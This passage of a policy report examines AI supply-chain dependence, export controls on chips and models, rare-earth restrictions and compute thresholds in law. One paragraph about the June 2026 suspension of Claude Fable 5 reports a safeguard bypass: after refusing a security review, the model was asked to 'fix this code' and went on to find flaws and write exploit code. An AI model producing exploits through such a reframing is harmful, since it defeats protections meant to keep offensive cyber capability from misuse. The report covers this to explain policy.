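| Argentina | 47.4 | 6 | 34.9 (compute) | 3 |
| Peru | 45.1 | 7 | 10.9 (compute) | Joint 15 |

Chile, Brazil and Uruguay are less than two points apart on the average, so their order means little. Peru's fall is much larger, because its score of 74.5 for institutions and regulation offsets its very weak computing infrastructure in the average.

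Neither ranking measures dependence well, because the data doesn't cover who controls the infrastructure. The gaps Aguayo lists include the nationality of operators, foreign jurisdiction over cloud providers and the difficulty of changing suppliers. A country could raise its compute score by hosting an American provider's cloud region.

### Combining a minimum with an average

The weakest-link rule ignores improvements in every layer except the worst, and one badly measured layer can decide the result. A geometric mean is a compromise that multiplies the scores and, for five layers, takes the fifth root, so a very low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. By this method, the United States and China tie at 3.03 in the five-country table, and South Korea scores 2.55. The United Kingdom and the UAE both get zero because each scores zero in at least one layer.

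The European Commission uses a different compromise to buy cloud services. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 for a contract worth up to €180 million, rates each service from level 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, such as legal control, supply chain and technology.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Companies outside the EU control the service, under foreign law |
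| 1 | EU law formally applies, but authorities can do little to enforce it |
| 2 | Authorities can enforce EU law, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| 3 | European companies have substantial but incomplete control |
| 4 | European companies have full control, with no critical foreign dependencies |

The Commission can reject a bid that misses the minimum level on any objective, so a supplier can't make up for too much exposure to foreign law with a high score on environmental sustainability. It then ranks the remaining bids by a weighted average, in which the supply chain counts for 20% and environmental sustainability for 5%.

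The levels describe individual services, so they can't measure a whole country's dependence. But they fit the decisions that governments make. A ministry could require level 3 for health records and accept level 1 for a public website. Any AI service that needs American accelerators would struggle to reach level 4 on its supply chain.

### When one number is useful

A parliament can understand a composite score quickly, and because the same rules apply to every country, the score gives a starting point for asking why one country scores higher than another. It can also show change over time, even if nobody agrees on exactly what a score of 60 means.

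An index can track change only if its rules and coverage stay the same. Consensus Drift describes an earlier version of the CNAS index with 139 projects, and the total had reached 184 by June 2026. CNAS dates only 41 new projects to the first half of that year, so at least four of the 45 additional entries are probably older projects that it added later. Bonn's new index covers more countries and uses a revised method, so differences from the old version's scores could reflect a change in measurement rather than a change in dependence.

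A profile with a separate entry for each layer is better for deciding what to do than a single score. The United Kingdom and the UAE have the same weakest-link score, but the UAE has a more urgent problem keeping foreign staff in a crisis, while British projects may wait longer for a grid connection. Even Aguayo, who calculates a composite score, finds the breakdown by area often more informative than the total.

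A profile also needs to name the state a country depends on for each layer. A single American order could stop the UAE's new chips, its hosted models and access to much of its stored data. Both the average and the weakest-link rule score each layer separately, so the UAE would get the same scores if three unfriendly states each controlled one of those layers.

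## What happened when supply was actually cut off?

Governments have cut off or restricted inputs to AI several times since 2022, so we can compare the four measures with what happened. The United States stopped foreigners from using two hosted models in June 2026, and it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for four years. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. In an older case, Europe built its own satellite navigation system although the United States never cut off Europe's access to the Global Positioning System (GPS).

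### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Customers could use Fable 5 through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds from the first day, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

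On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

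Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Reuters saw a copy, and the Miami Herald published its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The White House called the ban "a last resort", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

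Anthropic disputed the danger. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic gave the same work to older models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it chose the outside expert who supported it. It asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, to read the research, and she concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. CEPA describes the supposed bypass as asking the model to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the code for security problems.

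The government may have had another reason. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Such a fear would explain the haste better than the Amazon findings do, but nobody has confirmed the report. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

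The legal basis was new as well. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, and the export control office had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence, that users could copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). The essay argues that this defence would probably fail because the export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

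These doubts did not protect foreign users. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, as most companies would when refusing might breach national security law. To judge which state controls a supplier, we therefore need to consider what its government might order in an emergency, as well as what its courts have already approved.

### What users lost and how allies reacted

The cut-off ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

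The order concerned foreigners, but its clearest effect was on Anthropic, an American company, which by then had changed its product and its relations with the government. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

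*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that some businesses had built Fable 5 into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, so most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. Cyber defenders who needed the newest abilities lost more. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

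Opus 4.8 was a good substitute only because Washington left it out of the letter, which could have covered it too. If the ban had been permanent and wider, the best fallback would have been an open-weight model. In Raschka's scores, Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in late July, fell short of Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 4 November, surpassed it. This suggests that users would have waited between six weeks and five months for an equal open-weight model, which fits the earlier estimate of two to six months.

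China's Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the ban and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat both as responses to the ban. Large models take longer than a day or two to train, so the ban could have affected only when these models were released and how they were advertised.

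G7 leaders met in France that week. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technology sovereignty, challenged Washington to find "a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In South Korea, Kim (2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*) described agitation among allies that had relied heavily on American AI. The timing was awkward because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supply chains.

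On 5 June the US administration instructed its security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic disable a system on which allied governments depended.

European experts agreed that the ban was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted a large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Contracts offer limited protection against this kind of cut-off because a supplier that obeys its own government's order usually owes its customers nothing. Most of Anthropic's customers had no contractual remedy.

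The anger may not lead to much change. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected foreigners' communications. Kerry, then acting commerce secretary, remembers Europeans rushing to find alternatives to American technology. The distrust lasted, and the European Union's highest court has since struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States. Yet thirteen years later, France's family benefits fund still buys almost all its cloud services from American hosts.

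### Four years of chip controls

The chip controls on China have lasted far longer. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the policy, describes the aim as slowing China's progress while American companies pursued more general AI. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market that stayed just within the limits. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, widened the restrictions to cover those chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

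In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further and published a framework that would have capped how much computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect.

In January 2026 the United States loosened part of the policy by reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data centre company Introl, lists conditions including a 25% tariff and third-party testing. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also caps sales of each chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

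Chinese companies could also use restricted chips in other countries. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is located. Chinese developers could still rent chips owned by foreign data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a higher than normal risk that buyers would pass them on. It took effect on 19 November, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or end Chinese developers' access.

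The controls affected rented chips faster than owned ones. By 5 December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is a large effect for 16 days, though some of the business may resume under licence. China's installed chips kept running for years after the 2022 controls, as the four measures predict.

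SemiAnalysis also found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, that is roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million chips. This is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025, although the two estimates cover different periods and may count different chips. American lawmakers are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into chips that may have gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

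### Did the controls hold China back?

The case that the controls work rests mostly on the quantity of computing power. Only about a tenth of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, and Huawei makes a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Introl, which sells data centre services, concludes that the controls have widened the gap in computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited access to large-scale compute among the reasons Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency.

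Critics look instead at the quality of Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap with American models narrowed during three years of restrictions, because scarcity pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. They cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

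The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence about quality. They count tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so a cheap model that does a lot of routine work ranks highly. Large companies often buy directly from an American developer, and the figures leave out that usage. Direct tests show that the gap with the leading American models has narrowed but is still substantial. In the British and American government tests of July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On the browser-flaw test it scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

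Good Chinese models also don't show that China can manage without American chips. Chinese developers have used chips they bought before the rules changed, smuggled in or rented abroad. Some may also have distilled American models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing. If all these sources had been closed since 2022, their models might be much weaker. But the controls did not close them, and a realistic judgement of the policy has to take that into account.

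Some of the growth in China's chip industry would have happened without the controls, because China was subsidising it long before 2022. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to accept worse domestic chips, and Clayton and colleagues found that affected firms increased their research spending. The extra spending has not yet produced hardware comparable to Nvidia's.

The critics' best evidence is that when Washington relaxed its export controls, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying H200s, even though they were better than the domestic alternatives. It wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. The United States can therefore no longer undo the political effect of the controls simply by granting licences. So far, the controls seem to have deprived China of a great deal of computing power, but they also seem to have strengthened its commitment to replacing American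 suppliers and made it more lasting. That commitment will matter more than the lost computing power if Chinese chipmakers eventually catch up.

### China's rare-earth controls

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for each export shipment of seven of them. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that these include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. The licences slowed deliveries so much that Ford ran out of magnets and closed a car factory in Chicago for a week in May.

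In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls, along with refining equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign machines that contain American parts. Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea soon afterwards. In November China suspended the October measures for a year (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), but it kept the April licences. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

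A similar pause covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. China banned their export to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. It still forbids sales to American military users, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-controlled newspaper.

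The pauses were due to end in November 2026, but China extended each by only two months. The rare-earth suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027 and the gallium suspension until 27 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the Global Times that the gallium extension was a sign of goodwill. Global Rift described the rare-earth extension as a reminder of who "holds the switch". Both can be true, because a short extension keeps supplies moving while the two governments negotiate and lets China stop them again soon.

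The United States responded partly by paying for a replacement. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, and the repeated pauses discourage private investment because a company that spends a billion dollars on a refinery could end up competing with cheap Chinese supplies again. As Clayton and colleagues' argument about restraint suggests, China keeps more of its power over buyers if they never find it worthwhile to build an alternative.

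### GPS and Galileo

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats this as a close precedent for AI. Europe built its own alternative to GPS, Galileo, while Russia restored GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together these projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

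Most of the countries that paid for Galileo were American allies in NATO. The United States had not cut them off from GPS, but they wanted to be able to manage if it did. They also wanted work for their aerospace companies and a system under civilian control. European ministers approved Galileo's development in 2002, and it began offering services in December 2016. Many phones now combine signals from several systems, so losing GPS would do much less harm than it once would have.

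*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that American promises about AI are even harder to trust than promises about GPS, because the models belong to private companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors. But a European equivalent of a frontier model would need new spending every year to remain a substitute. A model can fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more.

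### Comparing the cases on the four measures

The entries below are rough judgements from the four histories. The GPS row describes Europe before Galileo.

| Case | Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction | Best substitute | Time to loss | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | United States: 100% | Open-weight models, though most users turned to Opus 4.8 | Hours | Six weeks to five months |
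| Advanced chips for China, since 2022 | United States: nearly all at first | Huawei's chips, plus smuggled and rented ones | Years for owned chips, weeks for rented ones | After 2030 for chips that match Nvidia's |
| Rare earths, 2025 | China: more than 90% of refining | Stockpiles, and magnets from other countries | Weeks | Years |
| GPS for Europe | United States: almost all civilian use | GLONASS, which Russia had neglected | Immediate, if it had happened | More than 14 years |

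Supplier share was almost the same in every case, so it is a poor guide to how much harm a cut-off did. Time to loss was a better one. The measures predicted that a hosted model would quickly become unavailable and that installed chips would keep working, and both happened.

The measures leave out how long a cut-off lasts. A country is short of an input from the time its stocks run out until it finds a comparable supply or the supplier relents, whichever comes first:

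shortage = the shorter of replacement time and duration of the cut-off − time to loss

For example, if a factory has stocks for two months and needs three years to find another source, a six-month ban leaves it short for four months. Fable 5 users were without the model for less than three weeks because the US government reversed its decision, not because they had found a replacement. A permanent ban would have done far more damage, even with the same values on all four measures. Governments cannot know in advance how long a ban will last, so they should plan for several durations.

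The cases also provide little evidence of how a country responds when an ally cuts it off for a long time. The June ban ended before any country could have built a replacement, and governments' angry statements are poor evidence of what they would have spent. The chip controls lasted, but they targeted a rival that already wanted its own chip industry. We also cannot credit the rare-earth controls alone for American concessions, since Washington and Beijing were bargaining over tariffs at the same time.

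Four cases are too few to separate such causes, and three of them concern American control of a technology. They are not a random sample, since successful threats may leave no public record. None of the four involved a deliberate cut-off of electricity, data or skilled people, so the estimates for those layers are less certain than for chips and models.

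## Which points in the supply chain give leverage for safety rules?

The governments in these cases used their control of supply mainly to protect their own security or to bargain over trade. They could also use it to enforce safety rules, such as requirements that developers test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect weights from theft. To do this, officials need to be able to track and withhold an input, which is much easier at some layers of the supply chain than at others.

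### What makes an input governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe four properties that make an input easier to regulate: officials can detect who has it, suppliers can withhold it from a particular user, officials can count it, and few firms supply it. Of the inputs they rated, only compute scored high on all four. The table follows their ratings for chips, data and talent, adds energy, which they did not rate, and separates hosted models from open-weight ones, which they treated as one group.

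| Layer | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to count | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | High | High | High | High |
| Energy | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Hosted models | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Open-weight models | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Chips and data centres give leverage for safety rules partly because very few companies make the most advanced chips, memory and lithography machines. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to sell it or can disconnect a customer who rents it. Officials can count chips and compare their published speeds. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it needs a large building and a grid connection. An owner could hide it underground, but probably at much higher cost.

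**Energy.** Officials can easily track electricity use because network operators meter it, but withholding power gives them leverage only locally. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes how Ireland's regulator requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand and to add renewable supply. A regulator could add safety testing to these conditions, but a developer who objected could build in one of the many other countries with available power.

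**Data.** Nobody can see who has copied a public dataset. Hospitals and platforms can withhold unpublished records, so data gets a medium rating for withholding. Officials can measure a dataset's size, but size is a poor guide to what a model learns from it. Too many organisations hold useful data for a regulator to supervise them all.

Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as hard to detect, because a developer can train one and use it in private. A hosted model that the public can buy is easier to find, and its provider can withdraw it in hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Few companies offer the best hosted models, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Open-weight models score worse because anyone can run a copy without telling the developer, and download counts don't show what people do with it. The strongest open-weight models come from a handful of companies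 in several countries.

**Talent.** Governments can identify many researchers from papers and profiles, but not those who join secretive laboratories. They can refuse visas, though civil liberties limit what else they can do. It is hard to compare researchers' skill because citation counts favour older people and vary between fields. A few institutions employ most of the people who can train frontier models, but those people can change jobs.

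Regulators who want to use chips to enforce safety rules have mostly applied those rules to training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Regulators can find a cluster of thousands of processors far more easily than every machine that might hold a copy of the model.

### Compute thresholds in law

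A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers like such thresholds because developers can estimate a model's training computation before anyone has tested the model, and because general-purpose models trained with more computation have usually been more capable.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer that sells such a model in Europe must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, even if it is based elsewhere. The Commission says its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model for testing, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or require the developer to withdraw the model. According to the National Law Review, a July amendment postponed other parts of the Act but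 not the rules for the largest models.

California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and other significant changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois have copied the threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

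| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
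| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Report large training runs and data centres, share safety test results |

These thresholds don't ban anything. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the Californian law. Developers know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials ways to check it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no Californian law yet sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In September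 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent checks and on "kill switches" for shutting down a model.

### The chips behind a training run

The Commission's guidelines give developers a formula for estimating training computation from their hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies it to its own training:

C = N × L × H × U

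N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the most operations each chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieve on average.

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100, and runs at 35% of its maximum for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip performs

10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 operations

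Dividing the thresholds by this number gives the size of the cluster.

| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with an H100's speed | About 3,700 | About 37,000 |
| Cost at $30,000–50,000 a chip | $110–185 million | $1.1–1.8 billion |
| Power at 1.3–1.8 kilowatts a chip | 5–7 megawatts | 48–67 megawatts |
| Chips with the average speed of Nvidia's 2026 output | Under 1,000 | Under 10,000 |

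A run of 10^26 operations would take about 26,000 chips at 50% of their maximum, or about 18,000 if the run lasted 180 days at 35%. Developers also have to count supporting machines. During one kind of training, *Thomson*'s developers used 32 extra chips to grade the model's answers and counted them as a separate block of hardware.

By the same formula, South Korea's A.X K1, trained on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days, took roughly 2 to 3 × 10^24 operations at 35% utilisation. That is at most about a third of the European threshold, so no rule in the table would apply to one of the best-known national models. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for more than 50 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations if the chips did nothing else. American chip controls therefore can't stop China from crossing the 10^26 threshold, but they limit how many such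 runs it can do and how far beyond 10^26 it can go.

### Who could see the run

Nvidia would know that a customer had ordered 37,000 chips, but not how the customer used them or whether it resold some. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would help track resales if buyers had to report them.

A cloud provider knows who is using its chips and for how long, because it assigns the chips and bills for the hours. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make cloud providers check their customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules on regulators' behalf. Executive Order 14110 would have made American providers report large jobs for foreign customers, but it was revoked. Rules for cloud providers also miss developers with their own data centres, which have no outside provider to report them.

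A state that hosts a data centre can see the building and its grid connection, and it can send inspectors. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with AI chips on their territory are better placed to enforce their rules than states that must do so abroad. Officials could, for example, require safety checks when a developer brings its data and code to a data centre. But most countries have no public cloud regions with AI chips, so their governments have none to inspect. A host could also easily overlook a training run of 10^25 operations, because the 5–7 megawatts it draws would not stand out among ordinary data centres.

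None of the three can reliably see all of a training run that a developer splits between several clouds or countries. The European rules therefore start with the developer, which must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will be among the most advanced. This works well for large companies that want to keep selling in Europe, but poorly for a developer that wants to stay hidden.

### What escapes a threshold

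Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the fastest rate, that reduction would take under seven months, and after a year 600 chips could do work that needs 37,000 today.

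Models can also gain ability after training by reasoning for longer over each request. In Ansari's illustration, a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning to match one trained with 10^26. The smaller training run needs only about 370 chips for 90 days. Yet Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches to thresholds all leave out computation at run time.

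*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time computation. This would better measure what a model can do, but someone would have to choose the weights. A provider could report how much computation its hosted model uses per request, but the developer of an open-weight model has no way of knowing how much its users run. Barnett offers some reassurance that if dangerous abilities require enormous amounts of reasoning, they may appear only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

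Distillation, or training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, also weakens thresholds based on training computation. The smaller model keeps much of the stronger one's ability, so its own training computation is a poor guide to what it can do. A developer can also split a training run among many small clusters, so that the total is above the threshold but no single site looks suspicious.

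A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, warned that a threshold nobody could update would eventually cover routine development while missing efficient smaller models. Ansari recommends using a threshold as a first filter and then testing the models that exceed it. The critics' concerns support that approach more than they support abandoning thresholds, because regulators still need some way to decide which of thousands of models to look at first.

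### The AI Diffusion Framework

The most ambitious attempt to manage AI risk through chip export controls was the US Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which was published in January 2025 and lasted four months. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including South Korea, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Few limits |
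| 2 | Most other countries, including the UAE | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Close to a ban |

The framework also required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the top tier. It did not restrict published weights or closed models weaker than the best open ones. Data centre companies could exceed the national caps if they met strict standards for cyber and physical security and kept most of their computing power in top-tier countries.

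The safety argument was that frontier training would stay in places where the United States and its allies could monitor it, with security that made the weights hard to steal. But the caps were generous. By the arithmetic above, a country with 50,000 H100s running at 35% of peak performance could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 66 days. The framework also had no rules on how developers should test their models, so a company could have met all the security standards and still trained a dangerous model carelessly.

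The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the framework. It argued that the rules would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the dozens of countries in the second tier. Agreements with individual governments replaced the rules. The UAE's deal that month provided for at least ten times as many chips in one year as the framework's basic cap would have allowed through 2027.

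### Checking where chips are

An export licence names a destination, but officials have few ways to tell whether a chip stays there. Engineers have proposed that the chips themselves could help verify their location. Suppose a licence allows a chip to be used in Singapore. A server there sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and returns. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

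A fast reply can prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine. An owner could disconnect the chip, though refusing to answer would be a warning sign. The check also does not show who is using the chip over the internet, so it would not detect a Chinese developer who rented accelerators in Singapore.

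American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on controlled chips, and the White House's July 2025 AI plan recommended exploring the idea. Nvidia later developed optional software that can report a chip's location. In August 2026, Barnett still treated systematic chip tracking as something governments had yet to do, and listed smuggling and secret military data centres among the obstacles. Customers may also worry about what else an American company could do with a connection to their chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask about alleged security risks in chips it sold there.

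Tracking would be much easier to introduce for new chips than for old ones, because a few factories make almost all the new ones. Every year of delay adds millions of untracked chips that governments would have to find by other means.

### Making trade depend on safety rules

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed using trade to spread safety rules between countries. States would set up an international organisation to certify governments, rather than companies, for enforcing agreed standards on AI developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

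Aviation offers a model for enforcing safety rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts new services by airlines from countries that fail its own safety assessment. Governments therefore have a commercial reason to supervise their airlines properly, and foreign inspectors don't have to check every aircraft.

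Applied to AI, the plan could give the UAE a reliable supply of American chips if the UAE enforced the rules on its own developers. The United States would need certification too, or its products could lose access to other members' markets. This requirement is the plan's main advantage over ordinary export controls, which don't restrict developers in the country that imposes them.

The plan also has serious weaknesses. It covers only civilian AI, so a military programme could continue without a certificate. Members would need to agree on what makes a model dangerous. Import bans would be hard to enforce, because customs officials can't easily tell whether a company used AI to design a car part. If China and the United States both refused to join, the remaining members would control some important steps in chipmaking but few of the models they wanted to regulate.

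Barnett describes a stricter agreement in which governments would ban training above a chosen amount of computation, move large clusters into monitored data centres, and let rival states verify the results. Because better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit, the agreement would also restrict some AI research. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers advanced AI an extreme danger, and the plan makes sense mainly for people who share that concern. But governments that wanted only to slow or steer development would need much of the same monitoring.

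### Does the leverage serve safety?

Governments now hold several levers over AI developers, but they use them for different purposes.

| Lever | Who holds it | What safety duties it has produced | Does it bind the holder's own developers? | Does it work once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
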